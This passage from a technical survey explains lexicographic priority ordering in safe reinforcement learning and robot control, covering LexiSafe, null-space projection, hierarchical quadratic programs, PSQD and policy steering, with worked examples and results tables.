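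Qiu and colleagues tested both earlier methods in a simulation where an agent has to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order. Each method had ten runs of a million steps. In the two-goal tasks, the cone algorithm got stuck on the third objective because good thresholds were hard to choose. Lexicographic PPO failed to avoid the obstacle, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the multiplier's settings. Their own method completed every objective. This is evidence that the older methods need careful tuning, but Qiu and colleagues used only one simple environment and were comparing the older methods with their own.

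### LexiSafe: learning from recorded data

LexiSafe, the method with which Yang and colleagues learn from recorded data alone, also uses a multiplier. It trains one critic for cost and one for reward, using only actions that appear in the recordings, and then updates the policy in two phases:

1. In the cost phase, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to lower cost than usual.
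2. In the reward phase, the same policy gives more weight to actions that led to higher reward than usual, minus λ times their extra cost. The multiplier λ rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit κ.

A version for several ranked costs runs one phase per cost before the reward phase. In both versions, the policy has to stay close to the one that produced the recordings, because the critics' estimates are unreliable for other behaviour.

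The guarantees depend on how much data there is and what it covers. To bring the errors in cost and reward below ε, the method needs a number of samples proportional to

T⁴ / ε², where T = 1/(1 − γ)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 takes sixteen times as much. The number also grows with the size of the network and with a coverage constant C. No policy under consideration may visit any situation more than C times as often as the recordings do. If no recorded driver ever braked hard, the guarantee says nothing about a policy that does.

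The two error bounds also don't limit the final policy's cost. The bound on cost applies to the policy at the end of the cost phase, and the bound on reward applies to the final policy. The final policy's cost depends on λ. In the single-cost version, the cost estimate used to adjust λ can come from a random batch of the recordings, which reflects the behavior of the original drivers rather than the policy in training.

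Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated robot tasks. Each figure below is an average over a group of tasks. Costs are fractions of the limit, so any value under 1 counts as safe.

| Method | Cost, 5 speed-limited tasks | Reward | Cost, 7 running and circling tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| LSPC-O | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| LexiSafe | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

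All three methods stayed under the cost limit on every task. LexiSafe had the highest average reward but also the highest cost, so a strict safety-first order would rank FISOR, an earlier method with hard constraints, above it in both groups. LexiSafe performs well as a constrained method, meaning one that accepts any cost within the limit.

A driving experiment compared two versions of LexiSafe, one that reduced crashes before speeding and one that did the reverse. Both met their limits in the intended sequence and then raised the reward. The order therefore controlled the sequence of training, but because both versions satisfied both limits by the end, the experiment doesn't show which limit would be violated if the two conflicted. Training on a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speeding and weights from 10 to 5,000 on crashes, never reached comparable safety.

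### Does gradient noise bring the problem back?

Gradient estimates are also noisy because they come from a limited number of trips. The timescale method is less affected by this noise than a table of Q-values, because its update is a weighted sum and errors in opposite directions cancel over many updates. If two routes have the same 0.1% collision risk but take 6 and 12 minutes, a strict comparison of collision counts often picks the longer one, whereas a weighted sum of gradients pushes the policy towards the shorter one on average.

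However, the noise in the safety gradient grows with the weight W, so a stricter order takes longer to learn. With 100 trips on each route per update, the estimated difference in risk has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. At W = 1,500, this is equivalent to 6.7 minutes, about as much as the 6 minutes the robot could save. At W = 100,000, it is equivalent to about 450 minutes, and the agent has to average roughly 5,600 updates to bring the error down to 6 minutes.

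Overestimating k₁ can cause a worse failure. Suppose 10,000 trips by the safest route produce 7 collisions instead of the expected 10, and the algorithm fixes k₁ at −0.0007. No policy can meet that standard once δ is small, so λ keeps rising and travel time loses its influence. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the estimate of k₁ converges to the true value, but the estimate can still be wrong after a finite training run.

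Projection is more vulnerable, because its errors don't cancel. Suppose the robot is choosing between the hallway, with a 0.1% collision rate, and the slow corridor, with 0.5%, and safety comes first. With exact gradients, the projection blocks every update towards the corridor. With 100 trips on each route per update, both collision counts are zero about 55% of the time, and the hallway has the higher count about 6% of the time. In both cases, the estimated safety gradient does not oppose the corridor, so the projection leaves the time gradient unchanged. The policy shifts towards the corridor on about 61% of updates and stays the same on the rest.

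Lexicographic REINFORCE has an extreme version of this problem, because its published form estimates each gradient from a single episode. In an episode without a collision, every safety reward is zero, so the estimated safety gradient is also zero and nothing protects the safety objective during that update. The problem did not arise in the mazes, where almost every episode gave information about the first objective. Tercan and Prabhu acknowledge that the method might be sensitive to gradient noise and expect that adding a critic would help.

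Qiu and colleagues found that early in training, when the agent has seen few states, biased critic estimates can make a harmful direction look acceptable. The agent then spends more time near a low-priority goal and learns little about the higher-priority one, which reinforces the bias. In their two-goal tests, this left the agent with a higher return on the fourth objective than on the third.

Their remedy is to draw a number N at random before each update and optimize only the top N objectives, so that every objective gets its turn. For the robot, half of the updates would then follow the safety gradient alone. But the time gradient still passes on 61% of the others, and with plain gradient steps the robot returns to the hallway only if a collision counts as more than about 900 minutes. The designer would again have to choose a weight, which the method was meant to avoid.

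## Task priorities and null-space control in robotics

Robot engineers have ranked tasks in strict order since the 1980s. Their controllers avoid much of the noise that learning agents face when estimating from trial runs which changes would harm a higher objective, because a controller can use a model of the robot's geometry to calculate which motions would disturb a higher-priority task. Exact ties are also common in robotics, because a robot with more joints than its task needs can usually perform the task in infinitely many ways. The controller can use a lower-priority task to choose among them.

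### Redundancy and the Jacobian

A person with one hand flat on a table can still swing the elbow. Engineers call a robot arm redundant for a task if it has more joints than the task has dimensions, which gives it the same kind of spare motion. De Luca stresses in the lecture slides *Robots with kinematic redundancy* that redundancy depends on the task. An arm with three joints that moves in a plane is redundant for putting its hand at a given position, which takes two coordinates, but not if the hand must also point in a given direction, which adds a third.

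Let q̇ be the list of joint speeds and ẋ the velocity of whatever the task controls, such as the position of the hand. At any given posture the two are related by

ẋ = J · q̇

The matrix J is the task Jacobian, with one row for each task dimension and one column for each joint. Each entry gives the effect of one joint's speed on one task dimension. J changes with the robot's posture, so the controller recalculates it every control cycle.

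A redundant robot can usually produce the same ẋ with infinitely many combinations of joint speeds. The pseudoinverse J⁺ gives the combination J⁺ẋ, which has the smallest sum of squares among all those that come as close as possible to the required ẋ. If the rows of J are linearly independent, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹.

The null space of the task contains the joint speeds that leave it unchanged, those with J · q̇ = 0. The projector

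N = I − J⁺J

where I is the identity matrix, turns any list of joint speeds z into one in the null space. This works because the pseudoinverse satisfies JJ⁺J = J, so JN = J − JJ⁺J = 0. Every exact solution of the task therefore has the form J⁺ẋ + Nz, and the controller is free to choose z.

Suppose a robot has two joints, and its first task is to make their speeds sum to 1. Then J₁ = (1, 1), and the pseudoinverse gives both joints a speed of ½. The projector N₁ has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). It turns z = (1, 0) into (½, −½), which speeds up the first joint by as much as it slows the second, so the speeds still sum to 1.

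### Adding a second task

Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa (1987), in *Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators*, introduced task priority as a way to use a manipulator's redundancy. They divide a job into subtasks ranked by priority and perform the lower-priority subtasks with the redundancy that the higher-priority ones leave.

The control law follows in three steps. The controller first writes down all the solutions of task 1:

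q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + N₁z

It then requires the second task to hold as well, J₂q̇ = ẋ₂, which gives an equation for z:

J₂N₁ · z = ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁

The right-hand side is the part of task 2 that the solution of task 1 has not already achieved. Finally, the controller solves for z with the pseudoinverse of J₂N₁. One factor of N₁ drops out, because N₁(J₂N₁)⁺ = (J₂N₁)⁺, and the result is

q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + (J₂N₁)⁺(ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁)

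If task 2 requires the first joint to move at speed 1, then J₂ = (1, 0). Task 1 already moves that joint at ½, so it needs another ½. J₂N₁ is (½, −½) and its pseudoinverse is (1, −1), so the correction is ½(1, −1) = (½, −½). Adding this to (½, ½) gives (1, 0), which satisfies both tasks.

Now suppose task 2 requires the speeds to sum to 0, which contradicts task 1. J₂ is then (1, 1) and J₂N₁ is (0, 0), whose pseudoinverse is also zero. The projector removes the second task, so the speeds stay at (½, ½).

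### Algorithmic singularities

The difficult case is when the tasks almost contradict each other. Suppose task 2 has the Jacobian (1, 1.01) and a target of 0. The control law then gives (101, −100), the only speeds that satisfy both tasks. If the second entry is 1.001 instead, the speeds are (1001, −1000). The speeds grow without limit as the second entry approaches 1, but at exactly 1 the tasks contradict each other and the speeds drop back to (½, ½).

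Neither task causes the fault alone. With only task 2, the joints would stand still. The fault comes from inverting J₂N₁, which is nearly zero, and engineers call it an algorithmic singularity. *Nullspace Structure in Model Predictive Control* (2019) distinguishes it from a kinematic singularity, which can occur with a single task, as when an arm at full stretch cannot move its hand any further outwards.

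The usual remedy is damping. Writing A for J₂N₁, the controller replaces the pseudoinverse A⁺ with

Aᵀ(AAᵀ + μ²I)⁻¹

This minimises the squared error of the second task plus μ² times the squared length of the correction, so it uses a weighted sum within the strict priority order. The table shows the effect in the two-joint example. The joint speeds sum to 1 in every row because the damped correction still lies in the null space of task 1.

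| Damping μ | Joint speeds | Result on task 2 (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (101, −100) | 0 |
| 0.01 | (34, −33) | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Task 2 left out | (½, ½) | 1.005 |

With μ = 0.1 the speeds are harmless, but the robot barely performs the second task. Damping also reduces accuracy away from singularities. In the earlier example with J₂ = (1, 0), the first joint would reach a speed of 0.99 instead of 1. De Luca notes that the basic method always leaves such an error, and that controllers can reduce it by raising μ only near a singularity. If the controller damps the first task too, the joint speeds sum to 0.995, so even the top-priority task falls short of its target.

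Some controllers use a cutoff instead. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) computes the pseudoinverse from the matrix's singular values, which measure how much freedom a task has left in each direction, and sets the small ones to zero. In this example, J₂N₁ has a single singular value, about 0.007, compared with 0.71 when J₂ was (1, 0). A cutoff adds no error while the singular value is above it, but the correction jumps when the value crosses it. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correction for task 2 drops from a length of about 10.7 to zero.

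*Singularity-robust task-priority redundancy resolution for real-time kinematic control of robot manipulators* (Chiaverini, 1997) takes a third approach. It solves the second task as if it were alone, then projects the result into the null space of the first. The controller never inverts J₂N₁, so the algorithmic singularity disappears, but this introduces an error in the second task that the exact law would avoid. If task 2 requires the first joint to have a speed of 2, the exact law gives (2, −1) and Chiaverini's gives (1.5, −0.5).

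### Torques instead of speeds

These laws command joint speeds, but many robots control the torque of each motor. A torque that the plain projector lets through may still disturb the task, because the same torque accelerates a heavy joint less than a light one. Oussama Khatib's operational space formulation, also from 1987, describes the robot's dynamics in terms of the task.

Suppose the first joint has four times the inertia of the second, and a lower task requires a torque of 1 on the first joint only. The plain projector turns this into torques of (½, −½). The joints then accelerate at 0.125 and −0.5, so the sum of their speeds, which is the first task, starts to fall. The remedy is to include the inertia matrix M in the inverse:

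J̄ = M⁻¹Jᵀ(JM⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹

The corresponding projector gives torques of (0.8, −0.2), so the accelerations are 0.2 and −0.2, which sum to zero. Khatib (1997) lists this property, dynamic consistency, among the main ideas of the framework. Both inverses are still used. For example, a walking controller in *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses the plain pseudoinverse for positions and speeds and the dynamically consistent inverse for accelerations.

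### Many tasks

Siciliano and Slotine (1991), in *A general framework for managing multiple tasks in highly redundant robotic systems*, extended the two-task law to any number of tasks. The controller starts with speeds of zero and N₀ = I, then adds one correction per task:

q̇ₖ = q̇ₖ₋₁ + (JₖNₖ₋₁)⁺(ẋₖ − Jₖq̇ₖ₋₁)

Here Nₖ₋₁ projects onto the motions that leave all previous tasks unchanged. Each task that is not redundant with those above it reduces the remaining freedom. A seven-joint arm that must place its hand at a point has four degrees of freedom left, and a one-dimensional elbow task reduces this to three. When none are left, the lower tasks have no effect. The projection plays the same role as the filter in a lexicographic MDP, but it removes directions of motion instead of actions from a list.

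### Limits and hierarchical quadratic programs

Pseudoinverses handle tasks that set a speed equal to a given number, but a joint limit matters only when the joint is close to it. Clipping the final speeds works poorly. If the first joint in the example can move at no more than 0.8, clipping (1, 0) gives (0.8, 0), and the speeds no longer sum to 1. A controller should instead change the speeds to (0.8, 0.2).

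Engineers first tried adding a force that pushes joints away from their limits and projecting it into the null space. But this force acts even when a joint is far from its limit, so it is unsuitable as a top priority, and at a low priority it cannot guarantee that the joint stays within its limit.

Oussama Kanoun and colleagues gave the general solution, a hierarchical quadratic program. A quadratic program minimises a sum of squares subject to linear equations and inequalities, and a hierarchical one solves a series of them. Escande, Mansard and Wieber (2014), in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, write level k as

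minimise ‖wₖ‖² subject to Aₖq̇ ≤ bₖ + wₖ

The variable wₖ is the amount by which the level breaks its constraints. Roboticists call it a slack variable, but it differs from the slack δ in a lexicographic MDP, since it records a violation that the robot can't avoid and is not an allowance that the robot may spend. An equation counts as two inequalities. Once the solver has found the smallest violation w₁\*, it keeps this as a fixed limit while it solves level 2:

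minimise ‖w₂‖² subject to A₁q̇ ≤ b₁ + w₁\* and A₂q̇ ≤ b₂ + w₂

Level 3 inherits the limits of both, and so on.

Suppose both joints can move at no more than 0.4. Level 1 enforces these speed limits, level 2 sets a target of 1 for the sum of the speeds, and level 3 sets a target of 1 for the first joint's speed. The limits can be met, but they cap the sum at 0.8, so the solver fixes the level 2 violation at its minimum, 0.2. Within the limits, only (0.4, 0.4) keeps the sum at 0.8, so the level 3 target has no effect. The solver thus minimizes violations in strict lexicographic order.

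A speed limit at the top priority level also keeps the joints from reaching 101 near a singularity, but the priority order still produces high speeds for little gain. With limits of 2 in either direction, the program selects (2, −1), which runs the first joint at full speed. This reduces the error on the second task by only 1.5% compared with (½, ½), from 1.005 to 0.99. Escande and colleagues suggest damping, limits on speed or acceleration, or having the controller detect near-singular tasks and drop them.

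Kanoun's method solves each level's constraints again at every level below, which adds computation time. Escande and colleagues solve all the levels together and start from the solution of the previous control cycle, since the robot's situation changes little between cycles. In tests on three movements of the humanoid robot HRP-2, their solver took 0.59 milliseconds per cycle on average, compared with 2.61 for Kanoun's. HRP-2 runs at 200 cycles a second, so all the computation in a cycle has to fit within 5 milliseconds.

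One simulated movement shows how the priorities work. HRP-2 had to reach for a ball while ranking its tasks in this order:

1. Respect the joint limits.
2. Keep both feet in place.
3. Keep the centre of mass above the area between and under the feet.
4. Reach the ball with the right hand.
5. Keep the ball in view.
6. Keep the centre of mass in a central band two centimetres wide.

With the ball in front, the robot satisfied all six. When the researchers moved the ball far to the left, the robot leaned out of the central band to reach it but kept its balance. When they put the ball out of reach on the right, the robot gave up the central band and then the view of the ball, and stopped as near to the ball as its balance allowed. On the real HRP-2, they gave keeping the chest upright and the legs in position higher priority than keeping the upper body still. The robot used only its right arm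 for a nearby ball, bent its legs for a lower one, and bent its chest only for a ball on the floor.

The commands also change smoothly as the robot moves, except where a task gains or loses a direction of freedom, as at a singularity. Escande and colleagues do not guarantee smoothness when a task is added or removed.

### Strict ranks and soft weights

*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes two dominant approaches to whole-body control, in which one controller coordinates all the joints of a legged or humanoid robot. One approach uses a strict hierarchy of tasks, and the other solves a single quadratic program that minimises a weighted sum of the task errors.

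If the robot can satisfy all the tasks exactly, weights and ranks give the same speeds. Even (101, −100) is the best answer for any positive weights, unless the sum also includes a penalty on speed. Weights and ranks give different speeds when tasks conflict. Suppose task 1 is for the joint speeds to sum to 1, task 2 is for them to sum to 0, and task 1 has W times the weight. The weighted program makes them sum to W/(W + 1), which is 0.91 for W = 10 and 0.99 for W = 100. Weighting always leaves some error in task 1, whereas a hierarchy keeps the sum at 1.

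This loss can be worth accepting. According to the 2025 review, a strict hierarchy limits a designer's ability to trade off soft objectives such as comfort and speed, and its motions can show artefacts when tasks switch. The review still describes the hierarchy as especially practical when people touch the robot, because balance and friction limits keep top priority however the person pushes.

In practice most controllers mix strict priorities with weights. *Experimental Comparison of Whole-Body Control Formulations for Humanoid Robots* (2025) weights the tasks but treats the laws of motion, foot contact, friction and torque limits as constraints that no weight can override, which amounts to a two-level hierarchy. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) likewise puts the physical limits in an initial set that the controller may never relax, and ranks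 the remaining tasks inside it. Designers can also weight tasks of equal priority, as *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) describes. That paper uses such a controller to generate training data for a learned policy.

Hierarchies can also preserve the higher-priority parts of a plan that the robot can't carry out in full. In *Whole-Body Control Framework for Humanoid Robots with Heavy Limbs* (2025), a planner supplies reference motions and contact forces that may be physically incompatible. The controller ranks limb motion above body motion and contact forces last, so it changes the forces first if the references conflict.

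Hierarchical quadratic programs have also worked on physical robots for more than a decade. Herzog, Righetti and colleagues (2013) tested them on a torque-controlled humanoid, where model errors and computation time might have made them impractical. They simplified the optimisation so that it ran fast enough, and the robot kept its balance.

### What the priority guarantees

The projector guarantees that lower tasks add only joint speeds d for which J₁d = 0. According to this model, the lower tasks therefore don't affect the first task at this instant. The robot may still be unable to achieve the first task at its current posture.

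Model accuracy matters most when the lower tasks use high speeds. Suppose the true Jacobian of task 1 is (1, 1.02) instead of (1, 1), because a part is slightly longer than the model assumes. The joint speeds (1, 0) still give 1 on task 1, but (101, −100) gives 101 − 102 = −1, so a 2% error reverses the motion of the most important task. Damping the lower task limits these speeds, which also protects the higher task.

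The controller holds each command for a few milliseconds while the posture, and with it J₁, changes, so the robot's position drifts from the plan. De Luca corrects this drift with a feedback term, so that the controller requests the planned velocity plus a multiple of the current position error. The same term corrects for disturbances and for a wrong starting position.

The controller does not protect aims that are missing from its priority list. In one of De Luca's examples, a seven-joint arm controlled by the pseudoinverse alone repeats a closed path with its hand near a person. The hand returns to the same point after each lap, but the joints do not return to the same angles. The rest of the arm therefore drifts, and on the third lap one of its links hits something.

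Keeping each task undisturbed doesn't prove that the whole system settles. For velocity control, Escande and colleagues prove that their scheme is stable if each task is stable alone and standing still breaks no limit. The errors are certain to shrink to zero only if the tasks don't conflict and no priority level is singular. Stability is harder to prove for torque control. *SafePR* (2025) explains that projection changes how energy flows through the controller, so proving each task stable separately is not enough, and describes stability as an open research topic.

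A motion that is harmless now may lead to a posture that prevents the robot from performing its first task well. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) addresses this by applying the strict priority order to a plan over the next stretch of time.

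## Applying a task order to learned robot policies

A null-space controller applies the priority order in every control cycle, using only the robot's current state. A learned policy is trained to maximize total reward over time, so ranking several learned policies means ranking their long-run results. A robot can follow the priority order at every instant and still perform poorly in the long run.

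### How a robot gets stuck

*Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has separately learned to avoid a U-shaped obstacle, its first priority, and to reach a goal, its second. In the combined environment, the obstacle stands between the robot and the goal, with its opening towards the robot. If the controller lets the goal-seeking policy act only where it doesn't disturb obstacle avoidance, the robot drives straight into the U and stops at the far wall, because any motion that brought it closer to the goal would cause a collision.

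A route around the outside would fully satisfy both tasks, but it starts with steps away from the goal. The goal-seeking policy never selects those steps because it learned its task without the obstacle, and the projection can't add them because it only removes motions from the policy.

Rietz and colleagues call this kind of priority local because the controller recomputes it in each state without considering what follows. Global priority compares whole policies. Driving into the U and going round it avoid collisions equally well, so going round ranks higher because it reaches the goal.

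### Prioritized soft Q-decomposition

A projector requires a Jacobian, which a learned policy doesn't provide. Rietz and colleagues proposed using the policy's Q-function instead. In a given state, a task's indifference set contains the actions whose Q-values are within a tolerance η of the best. This follows lexicographic Q-learning, except that the actions can be continuous, such as joint positions.

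The 2022 proposal had no experiments. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an algorithm, PSQD:

1. Train each subtask alone, without regard to the others.
2. For every subtask except the last, find the indifference set from its Q-function.
3. Let the last subtask choose among the actions that lie in all these sets.
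4. Retrain the lower subtasks under this restriction, starting with the second and working down.

Step 1 uses soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for its return. The resulting policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it takes an action whose Q-value is 1 below the best about 37% as often as the best action. The agent learns about many good actions, whereas an ordinary agent may settle on one, and this leaves more options for the lower-priority tasks.

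In step 3, let cᵢ be 1 if an action is in the indifference set of subtask i and 0 if it is not. The combined Q-function is

Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a)

Since ln 1 = 0, an admissible action keeps its value for the last subtask. Because ln x approaches −∞ as x approaches 0, any other action has value −∞ and probability zero, however much the last subtask would gain from it. Rietz and colleagues conclude that a single reward can express a lexicographic task. This is consistent with the result that no finite weight can do so, because the penalty is infinite. The designer can't write this reward in advance, because it depends on the Q-functions of the higher tasks.

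Step 4 gets the robot out of the U. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and the goal is 5 moves straight ahead, through the obstacle, or 12 moves round it. The goal task is first trained without the obstacle, so the straight path has a value of −5 and the robot drives in. During retraining, the update uses only admissible actions in the next state, and none of them passes through the wall. A robot that moves one step into the U has to move back out and then go round, which has a value of −1 − 1 − 12 = −14. Going round from the start has a value of −12, so the retrained robot does that.

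Retraining has to follow the priority order because separately trained tasks may have no acceptable action in common. If the first task rewards moving left and the second rewards moving right, their indifference sets may not overlap, which leaves no actions available for a third task. Retraining the second task using only actions in the first task's indifference set ensures that the second task's set is a non-empty subset of the first.

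Rietz and colleagues prove that the retrained values converge to the best ones under the restriction when there are finitely many actions and the values are stored in an exact table. The restriction still sets a tolerance for each state separately, so losses on the higher-priority task can add up over a trip.

### What PSQD protects

In the main test, an agent moves in a plane from a random starting point to an area at the top, with a ∩-shaped obstacle in the way. Combining the separately trained Q-functions without retraining gave an agent that never hit the obstacle but sometimes got trapped under it. Retraining solved this without new experience by reusing the transitions recorded while the agent learned the goal task alone, except those whose actions the obstacle task forbids. The retrained agent did about as well as the reference path planner.

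Rietz and colleagues then compared PSQD with five alternatives, including a weighted sum of Q-functions and a version of PSQD that subtracts 100 for a forbidden action instead of excluding it. Only PSQD avoided collisions while learning to reach the goal. It received less reward on the goal task than some of the others, which took the shorter way through the obstacle. The agent may still hit obstacles in the first stage, when it learns to avoid them without any restriction.

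The trained subtasks can also be ranked in different orders. With a third task of reaching the right-hand side, the agent went up and then across when reaching the top ranked second, and across and then up when reaching the side ranked second. On a simulated robot arm with a nine-dimensional action space, PSQD kept the arm out of a forbidden block even before retraining, whereas adding the two Q-functions sent the arm through it.

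How well the order holds depends on the tolerance, which Rietz and colleagues varied from 0 to 100 on the obstacle task:

| Tolerance η | Obstacle task | Goal task |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.25 | Optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63, 1.58 | Near-optimal | Large improvement |
| 3.98, 10, 100 | Agent drives through the obstacle | Optimal |

The failure at 3.98 is surprising, because each step inside the obstacle carries a penalty of at least 10. With exact Q-values and a discount factor near 1, any action that leads there would be excluded, so the network probably learned too small a gap in value between safe and unsafe actions. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable tolerance is hard to estimate for learned Q-functions, and recommend inspecting the values in a few key states.

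PSQD gives zero probability to actions that the higher-priority task's learned Q-function rules out, but these may not include every unsafe action. Suppose 20 unsafe directions each have an independent 1% chance of being wrongly allowed. At least one is then allowed about 18% of the time, and optimizing the lower-priority task will favour it if it is a shortcut. Collisions during retraining don't correct the mistake because the algorithm keeps the higher-priority task's Q-function fixed.

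### Other ways to combine a task order with learning

Retraining lets the lower-priority policy adapt to the later effects of the restriction. A robot with a model of its own motion can instead predict those effects by simulation. *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Funada and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual projector but replaces the controller for one task with a path integral controller. This controller simulates 10,000 random futures and averages their random inputs, giving more weight to futures with a lower cost. Each simulation includes the higher-priority controllers and the projection, so the average reflects what the robot will be able to do.

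In one simulation, a wheeled robot's first priority was to avoid a round obstacle and its second was to reach a goal. With simple feedback controllers for both tasks, it drove up to the obstacle, backed away and kept oscillating. With the path integral controller on the second task, it went around the obstacle and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The result was the same for two robots that also had to stay a set distance apart. This controller requires a model and a lot of computation, so Patil and colleagues use it only for the task that needs foresight.

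An older approach learns how higher-priority movements override lower ones. In *Learning Prioritized Control of Motor Primitives*, Kober and Peters (2012) taught a robot arm to bounce a table-tennis ball on a racket. They divided the task into three movements: getting under the ball, hitting it, and turning the racket. People demonstrated each movement separately. The algorithm learns the lowest-priority movement first, then learns for each higher one only the correction it must add to those below. The method therefore doesn't need an exact model of the arm, but because the corrections are fitted to demonstrations, they override the lower movements only approximately.

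Kober and Peters also do not fix the order in advance. They train a control law for each of the six possible orders of three movements and keep the one that holds the ball in the air longest. This ranks the orders by their long-run result, but the number of orders rises to 120 with five movements.

The learned policy can also have the highest priority in the hierarchy. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) uses a policy trained in simulation to move the robot's hand as it wipes a whiteboard, while a posture task works in the null space of the hand's motion. If the controller detects from the joints that the arm has hit something, it removes the direction of contact from the posture task so that the arm stops pressing on the obstacle.

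When the researchers put an unfamiliar object on the whiteboard, the policy wrongly moved the real robot to the right, into a plastic bottle. The comparison controller pushed nearly three times as hard and crushed the bottle. The hierarchy limited the damage but could not correct the mistake, because the mistaken policy had top priority. Rietz and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Quantao Yang and two co-authors that instead gives safety constraints priority and lets a policy learn only in their null space, though it needs the Jacobian.

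### Steering a policy without retraining it

Many recent robot policies are generative models that refine random noise in steps into a short sequence of actions resembling their training data. Retraining a large one for every customer is expensive. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) edit the action sequences the network produces without changing the network itself. In their main example, a delivery robot must avoid kerbs it cannot climb and, as a lower priority, should keep off lawns.

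Let C₁ be the kerb cost and C₂ the lawn cost of a planned path. Both are better when lower, so the method moves the path in small steps against a direction d. It chooses the d closest to ∇C₂ that still lowers C₁ at a required rate ψ:

d = ∇C₂ + λ∇C₁, where λ = max(0, (ψ − ∇C₁·∇C₂) / ‖∇C₁‖²)

The rate ψ is, up to a constant, the smaller of b·C₁ and ‖∇C₁‖², so it falls to zero as the kerb cost C₁ does. With ψ = 0, the update would be the half-space projection, under which a finite step can raise this protected cost. Requiring C₁ to decrease leaves a margin against such a rise, but only while C₁ is above zero.

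Suppose ∇C₁ = (−1, 1), ∇C₂ = (2, 0) and ψ = 0.5. Descending along ∇C₂ alone would raise the kerb cost. The formula gives λ = 1.25 and d = (0.75, 1.25), and descending along d lowers the kerb cost at the required rate. If a longer lawn triples ∇C₂, λ rises to 3.25 and the kerb cost still falls at the same rate. If the weight were fixed at 1.25, a step of 0.1 would instead raise the kerb cost by about 0.35.

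The policy proposes 16 paths at a time, and Jia and How apply the order again when choosing among them. They keep the paths within a tolerance of the lowest kerb cost, then from those the paths within a tolerance of the lowest lawn cost, then those that make good progress. They tested the method in a simulated town on 60 delivery trips, each with a possible route along the pavement. The table shows averages over three repeats and includes the best three of 12 weighted-sum settings, chosen on seven of the trips.

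| Method | Trips completed | Metres on lawn per trip | Trips off the lawn throughout | Trips stuck at a step | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Ordered choice only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Steering and ordered choice | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

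The weighted sums improved on the original policy but left the robot on the lawn more than twice as long as the ordered method did. Jia and How attribute this to varying trip lengths, since a weight that suits a short lawn may not suit a long one. The weights are also hard to interpret. The best settings weighted the lawn 25 to 100 times as heavily as the kerb, although the kerb had priority, presumably because the two costs are on different scales.

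When the scales were stable, a tuned fixed weight did about as well. On eight tasks in which a robot arm carries objects past others, the ordered method succeeded in 81% of attempts and the weighted sum in 78%, with nearly equal scores on both costs. On a task of steering a rod between six posts, both methods reached 100%, but the weighted sum did so only with a weight of 1. Its success rate was 45% at 0.01 and 90% at 10 and above. The ordered method reached 100% for every value of b from 0.1 to 1,000. Raising b changes little once λ is large enough to achieve the required decrease, but too large a weight pushes the rod away from the gaps.

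Weights can be even harder to set when there are three objectives. In a small example that ranked avoiding walls first, avoiding the lawn second and keeping the path short third, only 5 of 20 weight settings avoided every wall. A wall weight of 30 with a lawn weight of 3 did about as well as the ordered method, but raising the lawn weight to 10 made the path hit a wall in 189 of 200 trials.

The U-shaped obstacle remains a problem because the method doesn't retrain the policy or look further ahead than its short plans. Three of the 12 failed deliveries ended in dead ends. Steering had moved the robot to a place where the cost was low at the time, but the robot could then reach the goal only by climbing back onto a pavement that was too high for it.

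### Planning with ranked constraints

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) introduces TierCEM, which needs no pretrained policy. TierCEM builds on the cross-entropy method, a planner that samples many action sequences, keeps the best few, samples again around them and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions of the final plan, then replans.

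TierCEM changes how the planner picks the best few plans. Each constraint has a margin, which is positive if a plan satisfies the constraint. The planner discards the plans that violate the first constraint, then those that violate the second, and so on. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining plan, the planner keeps those that violate it least. This amounts to a thresholded order with every threshold at zero, except that the last constraint's margin still counts when all the constraints hold. Because TierCEM filters whole plans, it does not choose separately in each state, at least within the planning horizon.

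Progress towards the goal can be one of the constraints, and its rank matters. In one test, a lane to the goal ran through a forbidden disk, so the robot had to leave the lane or cross the disk. With progress ranked last, the robot stopped and violated neither of the other two constraints. With progress ranked first, it reached the goal in all 20 runs under each order of the other two, always violating the lower-ranked one and never the higher. Weights in a ratio of 25 to 1 gave the same result. At 2.5 to 1, the planner violated the higher-ranked constraint in 1 of 20 runs when avoiding the disk came first, and in 15 of 20 when staying in the lane came first.

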